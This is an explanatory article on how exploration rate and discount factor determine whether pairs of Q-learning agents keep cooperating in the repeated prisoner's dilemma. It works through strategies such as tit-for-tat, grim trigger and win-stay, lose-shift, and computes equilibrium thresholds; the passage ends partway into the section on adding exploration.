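# How exploration rate and discount factor decide whether Q-learners keep cooperating in social dilemmas

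## The game, the learners and the two parameters

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less when both defect than when both cooperate. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method from machine learning. An agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the table as rewards arrive. When two Q-learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma for many thousands of rounds, they sometimes learn to cooperate, although nobody programmed them to.

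Whether the cooperation lasts depends largely on two numbers that a designer sets in advance. The exploration rate, ε, is the probability that an agent picks its action uniformly at random instead of taking the one it rates best. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a reward that comes one round later.

Much of the recent work comes from people worried about pricing software. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the game's sense, at their customers' expense. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) and *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) both start from this concern. Other work, including *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), aims to get machines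 to cooperate, which requires the same mathematics.

### The game and what repetition adds

All the worked examples use the same payoffs. The table gives the agent's payoff. The game is symmetric, so swapping the two players' actions gives the other player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 0.8 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 1 | P = 0.2 |

Defecting earns a player 1 instead of 0.8 against a cooperator, and 0.2 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore gains 0.2 by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, their joint payoff falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Equivalently, each player starts with 0.2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 0.8. Without the starting 0.2, this is the donation game that Geng and colleagues study, with cost c = 0.2 and benefit b = 0.8. Adding a constant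 to every payoff doesn't change how the actions compare, so their formulas still apply.

The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Studies of the repeated game usually add the condition 2R > T + S because, without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating (Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou, 2011, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Here 2R is 1.6 and T + S is 1, so steady cooperation gives the pair the highest joint payoff.

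Repetition matters because players can react to each other's earlier moves. If the other player answers a defection with defection, the defector gains 0.2 at first but loses 0.6 in each later round of mutual defection, earning 0.2 instead of 0.8. A player who cares enough about later rounds will therefore forgo the initial gain. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but repetition also makes cooperative equilibria possible.

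Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the players never know that a round is the last and remember something of earlier rounds. In a known final round, both defect because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A memoryless agent keeps one estimate per action and cannot react to what the other player did, so it cannot punish defection. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that mutual defection is the only equilibrium for two such agents.

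### How a memory-one agent learns

The standard learner in this literature remembers exactly one round. Its state is the pair of actions just played, with its own action written first: CC, CD, DC or DD. In each state it can cooperate or defect, so its table has eight entries. Each entry is a Q-value, written Q(s, a): the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. After every round the agent corrects one of the eight, the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

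Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the larger of the two Q-values in that state. The sum r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) is a new estimate of the action's value. Each update moves the stored value a fraction α of the way to this estimate, where α is the learning rate.

Take α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both agents cooperated last round, so the state is CC. The agent's stored values there are 7.8 for cooperating and 7.4 for defecting. It would normally cooperate, but this time a random draw makes it defect, and the other agent cooperates. The payoff is 1, the highest in the game, and the new state is DC. Suppose the better of the two values stored for DC is 6.0. Then:

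- fresh estimate: 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4
- distance from the stored value: 6.4 − 7.4 = −1.0
- new value of defecting after CC: 7.4 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 7.3

The agent has just received the highest available payoff, but it now values defection less than before because defecting led to a low-value state. The Q-value gap in state CC, meaning the difference between the value of the preferred action and that of the other, has widened from 0.4 to 0.5. If the stored value for DC had been 8.0, the new estimate would have been 8.2 and the gap would have narrowed to 0.32. After a few more experiences like that, the agent would start to prefer defection. Whether cooperation lasts depends on how large the gap is and how often a run of bad luck or a change in the other agent closes it.

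Only one entry changes per round, so some entries are updated much more often than others. At α = 0.1, a value needs about seven updates to move halfway to a fixed target. An agent that usually cooperates after CC quickly makes that many updates to its value for cooperating after CC. Its value for defecting after CC changes only when it defects at random, so that value can stay out of date for a long time.

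Papers scale rewards differently, which changes the size of any gap they report. With the rule above, cooperating forever is worth 0.8/(1 − δ), which is 8 at δ = 0.9 and 80 at δ = 0.99. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply every reward by 1 − δ, which keeps all values between S and T. The agents behave identically if their initial values are scaled too, but a gap of 0.4 in the example would be 0.04 in their units.

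### What the discount factor means

δ is most directly read as patience. A reward one round away counts for δ times its size, a reward two rounds away for δ² times, and so on. A payoff of 0.8 ten rounds away therefore counts for about 0.28 now if δ = 0.9, but less than 0.001 if δ = 0.5.

The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − δ), so an agent can be thought of as looking about 1/(1 − δ) rounds ahead. That is 2 rounds at δ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Rounds beyond this horizon still count, and at δ = 0.9 they carry roughly 35% of the total weight. Small changes in δ near 1 have a large effect on the horizon. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it five times as long.

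Economists often treat δ as a continuation probability. Suppose that after each round the game goes on with probability δ and stops with probability 1 − δ. The expected number of rounds is again 1/(1 − δ), and a player who cares only about the expected total payoff should play exactly as a patient player would in an endless game. Laboratories use this device with human subjects, who cannot play for ever. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, rely on the equivalence to compare people with Q-learners at the same δ. (A footnote in Bertrand and colleagues has it backwards, with δ as the probability of ending.)

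A low δ does not cut the algorithms' training short, though. Kasberger and colleagues trained each pair until neither agent had changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed, even at δ = 0.5, where the horizon is two rounds. The discount factor determines how much the future counts in each update, not how much experience the agent gets, so calling an agent "short-sighted" because its δ is low does not mean it had little time to learn.

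Geng and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues, Waltman and Kaymak, and Kimbrough and Lu (2005) all write γ for the discount factor. In *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, Kimbrough and Lu also use δ for a number that sets the payoffs.

### Why agents explore, and two meanings of ε

An agent that initially rates defection higher in every state, and always takes the action it rates best, at first updates only its values for defecting. If one of these drops below the value for cooperating in the same state, the agent will try cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with suitably high initial values, two agents sharing one table can get from constant defection to cooperation without any exploration. But if the initial values for cooperating are too low, an agent never cooperates, so those four values never change and it cannot discover that they are wrong. Two agents that cooperate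 in every round, with no random moves, have the same problem. Each keeps updating a single entry, so neither could find out if the other's reaction to a defection changed.

Waltman and Kaymak list the conditions for the classical proof that Q-learning finds the right values. The agent must store its values in a lookup table, lower the learning rate in a suitable way, and keep trying every action in every state. The environment must be a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A second learner breaks this last condition, because the same action in the same state brings different results as the other agent changes. The proof then no longer applies, and the agent has more reason to keep exploring, since what it learned earlier may no longer hold. Meylahn and Schäfer similarly argue that firms whose markets keep changing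 will probably want pricing algorithms that never stop exploring. Many experiments instead shrink ε towards zero during training.

Q-learners usually choose actions by the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value, and with probability ε it picks one of the two actions at random. Half of those random picks are the action with the higher Q-value, so the probability of a tremble, in which the agent takes the action with the lower Q-value, is e = ε/2.

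A memory-one agent observes that its partner defected last round, but not whether a random draw or a changed Q-value produced the defection, and it has only one response stored for both. A random defection that helps one agent learn about the game therefore also triggers whatever punishment the other has learned, which is why ε can undo the cooperation it helped the agents discover. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, therefore treat erroneous moves and exploration moves as the same thing.

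The other agent's random moves affect the rewards and states an agent experiences, and therefore its estimates. These estimates only partly account for the agent's own random moves, because the max in the update rule values the next state as if the agent were certain to take its best-rated action there. Barfuss and Meylahn use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that averages over the agent's own random moves instead of taking the maximum. The two rules coincide at ε = 0 and differ more as ε grows, so a threshold worked out for one is only approximately right for the other.

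A worse trap is that papers mean different things by ε. Meylahn and Schäfer, Barfuss and Meylahn, Waltman and Kaymak, and Kasberger and colleagues all use it for the chance of a uniformly random action. In Bertrand and colleagues it is the chance of playing the non-preferred action, and Kimbrough and Lu likewise draw the exploratory action only from those without the highest Q-value. At the same printed number their agents tremble twice as often:

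| With ε = 0.1 | Chance of a uniformly random action | Chance of the non-preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble probability of one agent | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance that at least one of the two trembles in a round | 9.75% | 19% |
| Average wait for a tremble by either agent | about 10 rounds | about 5 rounds |

The range that a paper allows for ε often shows which convention it uses. Bertrand and colleagues keep ε below 1/2, because at 1/2 their agents choose either action with equal probability. Under the uniform convention, used from here on, this happens at ε = 1. Doubling the ε values of Bertrand and colleagues and of Kimbrough and Lu converts them to the uniform convention, so Kimbrough and Lu's 0.01 becomes 0.02.

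Some models also add noise unrelated to learning. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* uses ε with a subscript for the learner's exploration rate, set at 0.10, and plain ε for "trembling-hand" noise on the actions. The plain ε is therefore not comparable to the exploration rates in other papers.

### Four strategies

An agent's strategy is the action with the highest Q-value in each of the four states. With two possible actions in each state, there are 16 possible strategies and 256 possible pairings of two agents' strategies. Four of the 16 strategies come up repeatedly.

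| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-defect (AD) | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger (GT) | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | D | C | D |

All-defect always defects. Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The textbook version punishes a single defection forever, but with only one round of memory, an agent using grim trigger starts cooperating again if both players happen to cooperate in the same round, even by accident. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. It differs from grim trigger only in its response to mutual defection, but this difference matters a lot once agents occasionally deviate from their strategies. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.

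The order of the letters matters only for tit-for-tat. The other three strategies respond to CD and DC in the same way, so swapping whose action comes first doesn't change them. The same swap turns tit-for-tat into an agent that repeats its own last move instead of its partner's.

Two Q-learners with one round of memory cannot settle on tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy in the study of cooperation, because it is not the best reply to itself. Sandholm and Crites (1996) carried out the early study of Q-learners in this game, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In some of their experiments the opponent always played tit-for-tat, and all the learners found the optimal way to play against it. In others the opponent was a second Q-learner, and every type of agent had difficulty. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to each learner facing an opponent whose behaviour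 kept changing, and to the agents having no prior policy that favoured cooperation.

They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, whether the agents stored values in a lookup table or in a recurrent neural network (which can in principle carry information from arbitrarily far back), and how exploration changed over time. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration schedules did best. According to Waltman and Kaymak, the agents without memory always learned to defect. The benefit of longer exploration is compatible with the idea that random moves wreck cooperation, because an agent can explore for longer while learning and then stop making random moves.

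### Three questions behind the word "stable"

Claims that learned cooperation is "stable" can answer any of three questions, and the answers can disagree.

The cooperative strategy is an equilibrium if, when both agents play it and tremble at rate e, the prescribed action in every state is worth more than the alternative. Geng and colleagues prove that if the prescribed action is strictly better in every state for both agents, the corresponding Q-values are a stable resting point, meaning that expected updates bring them back after a small disturbance. The payoffs, δ and ε are enough to check this condition without simulation. All-defect passes the same test at every setting, so even when win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, the test doesn't determine which of the two strategies a given pair of agents will end up playing.

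Whether Q-learners reach an equilibrium strategy depends on their initial Q-values, on α and on chance. Barfuss and Meylahn computed the learning path with all sampling noise removed, starting from 250 random sets of initial values. At best, 40 to 50% of these starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, even though the strategy was an equilibrium at those settings.

With ε and α held constant, no pair of agents keeps the same strategies forever, because a long enough run of trembles can close any gap between Q-values. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure occupation time, the fraction of rounds that the learners spend in a given pair of strategies. They also measure it for outcomes such as CC. The two figures can differ because agents who hold a cooperative strategy in every round can still play DD in some of them, when a tremble sets off the punishment that the strategy prescribes.

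The way cooperation is measured determines which of these questions an experiment can answer. Kasberger and colleagues trained their agents with a shrinking exploration rate, then froze the Q-values, turned exploration off and recorded 1,000 rounds of play. Their cooperation rates show how the agents behaved once learning had ended, but not whether cooperation would have survived continued exploration.

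Kimbrough and Lu kept exploration on at a low rate and reported the last 100 of 200,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a discount factor of 0.95 and ε-greedy choice throughout, 35% of those rounds were mutual cooperation and 55% mutual defection. This could mean either that about 35 pairs had settled on cooperation and most of the rest on defection, or that every pair moved in and out of cooperation and cooperated about a third of the time. A designer might fix the first problem with a better starting point, but the second might need a larger Q-value gap or fewer random moves. Telling the two apart requires following individual pairs over a long stretch with exploration still on, because the average over runs could be the same in both cases.

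## What one random defection does to each strategy

As long as two agents explore, each will occasionally defect on a cooperating partner. In a real learner, each such defection also changes a Q-value, and enough of them can change the strategy. But a single defection can do a lot of damage even without learning, so the strategies below stay fixed and errors affect only the players' moves.

### Judging a strategy by its mistakes

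Game theorists were concerned about accidental defections long before anyone trained a Q-learner. An equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two grim-trigger players who never err stay in mutual cooperation (CC) forever, so they never have to follow their strategies' instructions for the other three outcomes. Those instructions could include threats that neither player would want to carry out, and the pair would still be an equilibrium.

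The economist Reinhard Selten first dealt with this by requiring equilibrium play in every subgame, that is, every part of the game that forms a game of its own, whether or not the players ever reach it. A decade later, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) concluded that some difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained, and proposed a stricter test. In this test, players may make mistakes, called trembles, so every possible move has at least a small probability. Every situation then comes up sooner or later, and every entry in the strategy affects the payoff. Roughly, a strategy passes if it is still a best reply when trembles are very rare.

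An ε-greedy agent has a trembling hand by construction, with e = ε/2. But Selten let the trembles shrink towards zero, while an exploration rate stays where the designer set it. Selten's test also covers only whether a player would want to follow the strategy after a slip, not whether the players would be cooperating. Grim trigger passes if the players care enough about the future, even though it is very bad at sustaining cooperation.

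### Round by round

Suppose both players have been cooperating, player 1 defects by accident in round 1, and neither player makes another mistake. Player 1's move comes first in each pair of letters.

| Round | Two TFT players | Two GT players | Two WSLS players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CC | CC | CC |
| 1 (the slip) | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | CD | DD | DD |
| 3 | DC | DD | CC |
| 4 | CD | DD | CC |
| 5 | DC | DD | CC |

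With tit-for-tat, player 2 defects in round 2, copying player 1's defection, while player 1 cooperates, copying player 2's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in every later round, so each alternates between earning 1 and 0. This averages 0.5 per round, compared with 0.8 under steady cooperation. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call these exchanges "long and costly vendettas".

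Player 1 could end the cycle of retaliation alone by cooperating. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, compare continuing tit-for-tat after the slip with cooperating from then on. Player 1 gets 0 in round 2 either way. After that, tit-for-tat earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while cooperating earns 0.8 every round. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better at any δ above 0.25.

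This is also why tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself. A tit-for-tat partner responds only to the player's last move. After both CC and CD that move was C, so the partner will cooperate next and the player faces the same future. Yet tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation after CC and defection after CD, which can both be optimal only if the two actions are worth exactly the same. Usui and Ueda show that this requires T + S = R + P and δ = (T − R)/(R − S). The payoffs here satisfy the first condition, and the second then gives δ = 0.25. Even at that value the player is indifferent between the two actions, so the slightest change in a Q-value could change which one it chooses.

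Two grim-trigger players both defect from round 2 onwards, until both happen to slip into cooperation in the same round.

After one random defection, players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round and then return to cooperating. Player 1, who slipped, gains 0.2 from the slip and loses 0.6 in round 2. Player 2 loses 0.8 and then 0.6. The repair works because both players defect in the same round, so both can see when the punishment is over. Under tit-for-tat, the player who slipped returns to cooperating while the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting indefinitely.

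### How much cooperation survives in the long run

More slips follow the first, some of them during a vendetta or a punishment. The long-run effect is still easy to calculate because the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. The game is therefore a Markov chain with four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, and any positive tremble probability gives each state a definite long-run share of the rounds. Baek and colleagues describe the method, using ε for the tremble probability, which is e here. The figures below are calculated from this chain for fixed strategies. They are not experimental results, and they don't depend on the payoffs or δ.

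If ε = 0.1, then e = 0.05, and both players carry out their intended moves with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. A spell of mutual cooperation therefore lasts about 10 rounds on average under all three strategies, which differ in what it takes to restore cooperation.

For grim trigger, both players must slip at once, which has probability e² = 0.0025 per round. The average wait is 400 rounds. Ten rounds of cooperation for every 400 without it come to about 2.5%. The exact share is e/2, which follows from setting the flow out of CC equal to the flow into it:

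share of CC × (2e − e²) = (1 − share of CC) × e²

When both players use tit-for-tat, mutual cooperation (CC) leads to CC, mutual defection (DD) leads to DD, and CD and DC alternate as the players take turns retaliating. A single slip turns mutual cooperation or mutual defection into this alternation, and a single slip during the alternation leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability. No two outcomes have the same intended successor, and random slips spread play evenly. Each outcome therefore occurs 25% of the time, and the pair spends half its time alternating.

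Two players using win-stay, lose-shift always intend the same move, so their moves differ only when exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) = 9.5% in every round. In the other 90.5% of rounds their moves match, and after a match both intend to cooperate and succeed with probability 0.9025. Both therefore cooperate in 0.905 × 0.9025 = 81.7% of rounds. Once cooperation breaks down, it takes 2.3 rounds on average to return, slightly more than the two rounds in the trace because a second slip sometimes delays the recovery.

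| Both players use | CC, ε = 0.1 | One defects, ε = 0.1 | DD, ε = 0.1 | CC, ε = 0.01 | One defects, ε = 0.01 | DD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| TFT | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| GT | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 98.8% |
| AD | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.0025% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

With the payoffs used here and ε = 0.1, a player in a win-stay, lose-shift pair averages 0.72 per round, compared with 0.50 for tit-for-tat, 0.24 for grim trigger and 0.23 for all-defect. Although grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, it averages barely more than constant defection.

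Reducing exploration tenfold helps only the win-stay, lose-shift pair. Its share of rounds lost is close to 2ε when ε is small, since each slip loses two rounds and either player can slip. For tit-for-tat, the lower rate lengthens the cooperative phases and the others alike, so the share of rounds with mutual cooperation stays at 25%. Grim trigger does worse at the lower rate. Cooperation lasts about 100 rounds instead of 10, but takes 40,000 rounds to return instead of 400, because the chance that both players slip at once falls with the square of ε.

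At ε = 0, all three cooperative pairs would stay in CC forever if they started there. A designer who turns off exploration before measuring could therefore record 100% cooperation from two agents that would cooperate only 0.25% of the time at ε = 0.01. A short test can also overstate cooperation. Two grim-trigger agents that start in CC at ε = 0.01 would cooperate in roughly 10% of the first 1,000 rounds, far above their long-run share.

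Published figures can look different because they measure cooperation differently. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, tabulate how often each of the 16 memory-one strategies cooperates with a copy of itself as errors become vanishingly rare. Grim trigger gets 0 and win-stay, lose-shift gets 1, but tit-for-tat gets 1/2 because they count one player's cooperative moves rather than the rounds in which both cooperate. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* likewise reports that two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make errors earn as little in the long run as two players who choose at random.

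### What errors change in the theory of repeated games

Most of the theory on errors comes from evolutionary biology. It deals with populations in which successful strategies spread, so its results about which strategy wins do not carry over directly to two Q-learners. But any two fixed strategies play each other the same way in both settings.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare newcomer can displace once everyone uses it. Earlier work had shown that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, could be evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can be stable if there is always some chance of a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes help because they expose differences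 between strategies. Without them, a player who would never retaliate behaves exactly like a grim-trigger player as long as everyone cooperates, so there is no selection against it.

Boyd found that unconditional defection and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet the condition. Ordinary tit-for-tat can't, because a player does better by ending a cycle of retaliation than by continuing it. So mistakes make stable cooperation possible, but defection can also be stable.

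Nowak and Sigmund brought win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, to prominence in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They simulated evolution in mixed populations of strategies that cooperate with given probabilities, and Pavlov did unexpectedly well. They attribute its success to two advantages over tit-for-tat. It can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection against someone who always cooperates, the outcome is DC, so a Pavlov player keeps defecting and receives 1 per round until another slip. This protects a Pavlov population, because unconditional cooperators cannot spread through it and then be exploited by defectors.

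Tit-for-tat populations lack that protection. In simulations by Baek and colleagues, unconditional cooperators displaced tit-for-tat players because they avoided cycles of retaliation, and then defectors displaced the cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that among deterministic strategies that react only to the other player's last move, repetition strongly favours cooperation if nobody errs but gives it no advantage once there is any error. Among deterministic memory-one strategies, which include win-stay, lose-shift, repetition still favours cooperation at low error rates, but this advantage disappears as errors become more frequent.

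The classic way to fix tit-for-tat is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability after the other player defects. Baek and colleagues give this probability as 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a generous player forgives three defections out of four on average. Ignoring slips and discounting, forgiving more often would make defection more profitable than cooperation. At this rate, someone who always defects against the generous player earns an average of 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8 per round, the same as each player earns from mutual cooperation.

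After a random defection, the injured player cooperates in the next round with probability 0.75. Otherwise that player retaliates, and the other player can then forgive or retaliate in turn. By the same Markov calculation, two such players both cooperate in 87.5% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 98.7% at ε = 0.01, slightly more than two win-stay, lose-shift players in both cases.

### Why an ε-greedy learner cannot be generous

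An ε-greedy agent can't learn this strategy because it has one preferred action in each state and departs from it only when it explores at random. Under the rule that Barfuss and Meylahn use, an agent with ε = 0.1 therefore cooperates with probability either 95% or 5% in each state. Setting ε = 0.5 would let it forgive 75% of the time, but it would then also defect a quarter of the time after mutual cooperation. An agent whose two Q-values in a state are nearly equal might switch back and forth between the actions, which could look like partial forgiveness over a long stretch, but it can't hold the frequency at a useful level.

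This limit comes from the learning rule, not the game. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies learners whose strategy consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperated and one for cooperating after a defection. Each can take any value between 0 and 1, so these learners can play generous tit-for-tat.

An agent with one preferred action per state has 16 possible strategies. According to Murase and colleagues, only three of them approach full cooperation with a copy of themselves as errors vanish: unconditional cooperation, a strategy that defects only after mutual defection, and win-stay, lose-shift. The first two restore CC immediately after a single slip, but a player can defect on them without punishment, so neither is ever an equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift can be one if the players are patient enough and b is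 at least 2c, as it is here (b = 4c).

Evolutionary simulations by Baek and colleagues suggest that restricting players to deterministic strategies does little harm when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly. Under that condition, populations with only deterministic memory-one strategies cooperated more than populations that could also randomise. Some of the randomising strategies resembled win-stay, lose-shift but cooperated only some of the time after mutual defection, so they took longer to return to cooperation after an accidental defection. For example, two players who cooperate with probability one half after mutual defection would both cooperate in about 59% of rounds at ε = 0.1, compared with 82% for two players using pure win-stay, lose-shift.

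When c is large relative to b, the comparison can reverse. An unconditional defector facing win-stay, lose-shift earns T and P in alternate rounds, because the other player tries to cooperate again after each DD. The average of T and P exceeds R once c is more than half of b. Players who cooperate only occasionally after mutual defection are harder to exploit this way. Baek and colleagues found that such randomising could increase cooperation when c is high, but an ε-greedy learner does not have that option.

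Simulated Q-learners do find win-stay, lose-shift, along with other cooperative strategies. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) ran pairs of ε-greedy learners for a million rounds each, with constant exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and examined the strategies they held at the end. A pair of strategies counted as cooperative if it led out of mutual defection and left neither player exploited more than half the time, which excludes two grim-trigger players. Most of the pairs that qualified used win-stay, lose-shift, unconditional cooperation, or an oscillating strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The oscillating pairs cooperate in only half of the rounds, so Schaefer's share of cooperative strategies doesn't measure how often the agents cooperated. Unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium,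 so agents that held it at the end might not have kept it.

All of this assumes that both players move at the same time. If they take turns, they cannot start and stop punishing together. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that, with errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy in the alternating game requires players to randomise after mutual defection, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. ε-greedy agents randomise only when they explore, so two that move in turn, like sellers who reprice on different days, would have no stable way to forgive with only one round of memory.

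## Computing whether cooperation is an equilibrium at a given discount and exploration rate

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) recovers from random defections, but two learners will keep it only if neither does better by dropping it. To check this, we assume both agents play WSLS and compute the Q-value gap in each of the four states. The gap is the value of taking the prescribed action now minus the value of taking the other action now and returning to WSLS afterwards. All four gaps must be positive for the learners to keep WSLS.

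It is enough to consider one departure at a time. By the one-deviation principle from game theory, which Bertrand and colleagues also use, a player who cannot gain by departing once cannot gain by departing repeatedly.

### Without exploration

Take two grim-trigger (GT) agents who have just cooperated. An agent that defects gains T − R in this round and loses R − P in every later round, because its partner never cooperates again. Discounted, those losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). They outweigh the gain if

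δ > (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs used here (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2, S = 0), this is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the other three states, the partner defects now and in every later round whatever the agent does. Cooperating there would only lower the agent's payoff from P to S, so these states add no condition.

Under WSLS the punishment lasts one round. A defector gains T − R, loses R − P in the next round, and is then back in mutual cooperation. Defection therefore doesn't pay if δ(R − P) > T − R, or

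δ > (T − R)/(R − P)

This is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The comparison after mutual defection is the same, because a WSLS partner cooperates after DD just as it does after CC. After a mismatch (CD or DC), the partner will defect, and the agent does better by defecting too at any δ. It then earns P and cooperation resumes a round later, whereas cooperating would earn only S and create another mismatch, delaying the recovery.

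For a donation game with cost c and benefit b, the two thresholds are c/b and c/(b − c), as Geng and colleagues write them.

GT is always an equilibrium when δ is high enough, because the threatened loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The loss from WSLS's punishment is never more than R − P, so if the temptation T − R is at least that large, WSLS is not an equilibrium at any δ below 1. Usui and Ueda state the requirement as T + P < 2R. The textbook payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) narrowly fail it, because defecting gains 2 and the punishment takes away only 2δ. Kimbrough and Lu used these payoffs, so the mutual cooperation in 35% of their final rounds cannot have been sustained by a WSLS equilibrium.

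| Payoffs T, R, P, S | GT needs δ above | WSLS needs δ above |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 (used here) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.25, 1, 0, −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last two rows are the games that Barfuss and Meylahn study. In every row, GT is an equilibrium for some range of δ where WSLS is not. It is correct but of little use to claim that cooperation is an equilibrium in that range, because two GT agents that keep exploring hardly ever cooperate.

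Players with a longer memory can punish defection for longer. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the equilibrium analysis to players who remember two rounds and so have 65,536 deterministic strategies instead of 16. One of these strategies defects for two rounds after a mismatch before cooperating again. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this punishment lowers the defector's discounted payoff by 2δ + 2δ², which exceeds the gain of 2 from defecting once δ is above about 0.62. A designer who cannot change such payoffs could therefore try adding a round of memory, which makes the Q-table four times as large.

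### Sixteen candidates, three equilibria

Usui and Ueda examined all 16 memory-one strategies. In their model, one player learns the best strategy against a fixed opponent, then the opponent does the same, and they keep alternating. A symmetric equilibrium is a strategy that both players hold and neither changes when its turn comes.

For each strategy, they assumed that both players use it, solved for the eight Q-values, and checked whether the strategy's chosen action had the higher Q-value in every state. Under unconditional cooperation, cooperating after CC is worth R/(1 − δ), while defecting is worth T + δR/(1 − δ) because the partner never reacts. Defecting is therefore worth T − R more, which contradicts the assumption that cooperating has the higher Q-value.

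Only all-defect (AD), GT and WSLS passed the check over a range of δ. According to Barfuss and Meylahn, these are the only three equilibria among all strategy pairs when ε is small, so letting the two agents use different strategies adds no equilibria. A few other strategies pass only at isolated values of δ. One of them, which cooperates only after DC, passes at δ = (P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.2 here. No one could tune a learner to exactly such a value, and the agent would be indifferent there.

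Tit-for-tat (TFT) is also never a strict best reply to itself, whatever the payoffs, δ or ε, because it prescribes different actions after CC and CD while a TFT partner treats the two alike, with or without exploration.

What would a learner do against a TFT partner? With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs 0.2 now. It also raises the probability that the partner cooperates next round from e to 1 − e, and the partner's cooperation is worth 0.8. The gap in favour of cooperating is therefore

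−0.2 + δ(1 − ε) × 0.8

in all four states. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 this is 0.38, so the learner should cooperate always, even after the partner has defected. If δ(1 − ε) is below 0.25, it should defect always. Geng and colleagues report the same split without exploration, at δ = c/b. Either way, the learner stops playing TFT.

### Adding exploration

When its partner explores, an agent can't be sure what the partner will do. The calculation still has two parts, the payoff in this round and the effect on later rounds, but each is now an average over the partner's possible actions, including exploratory ones.

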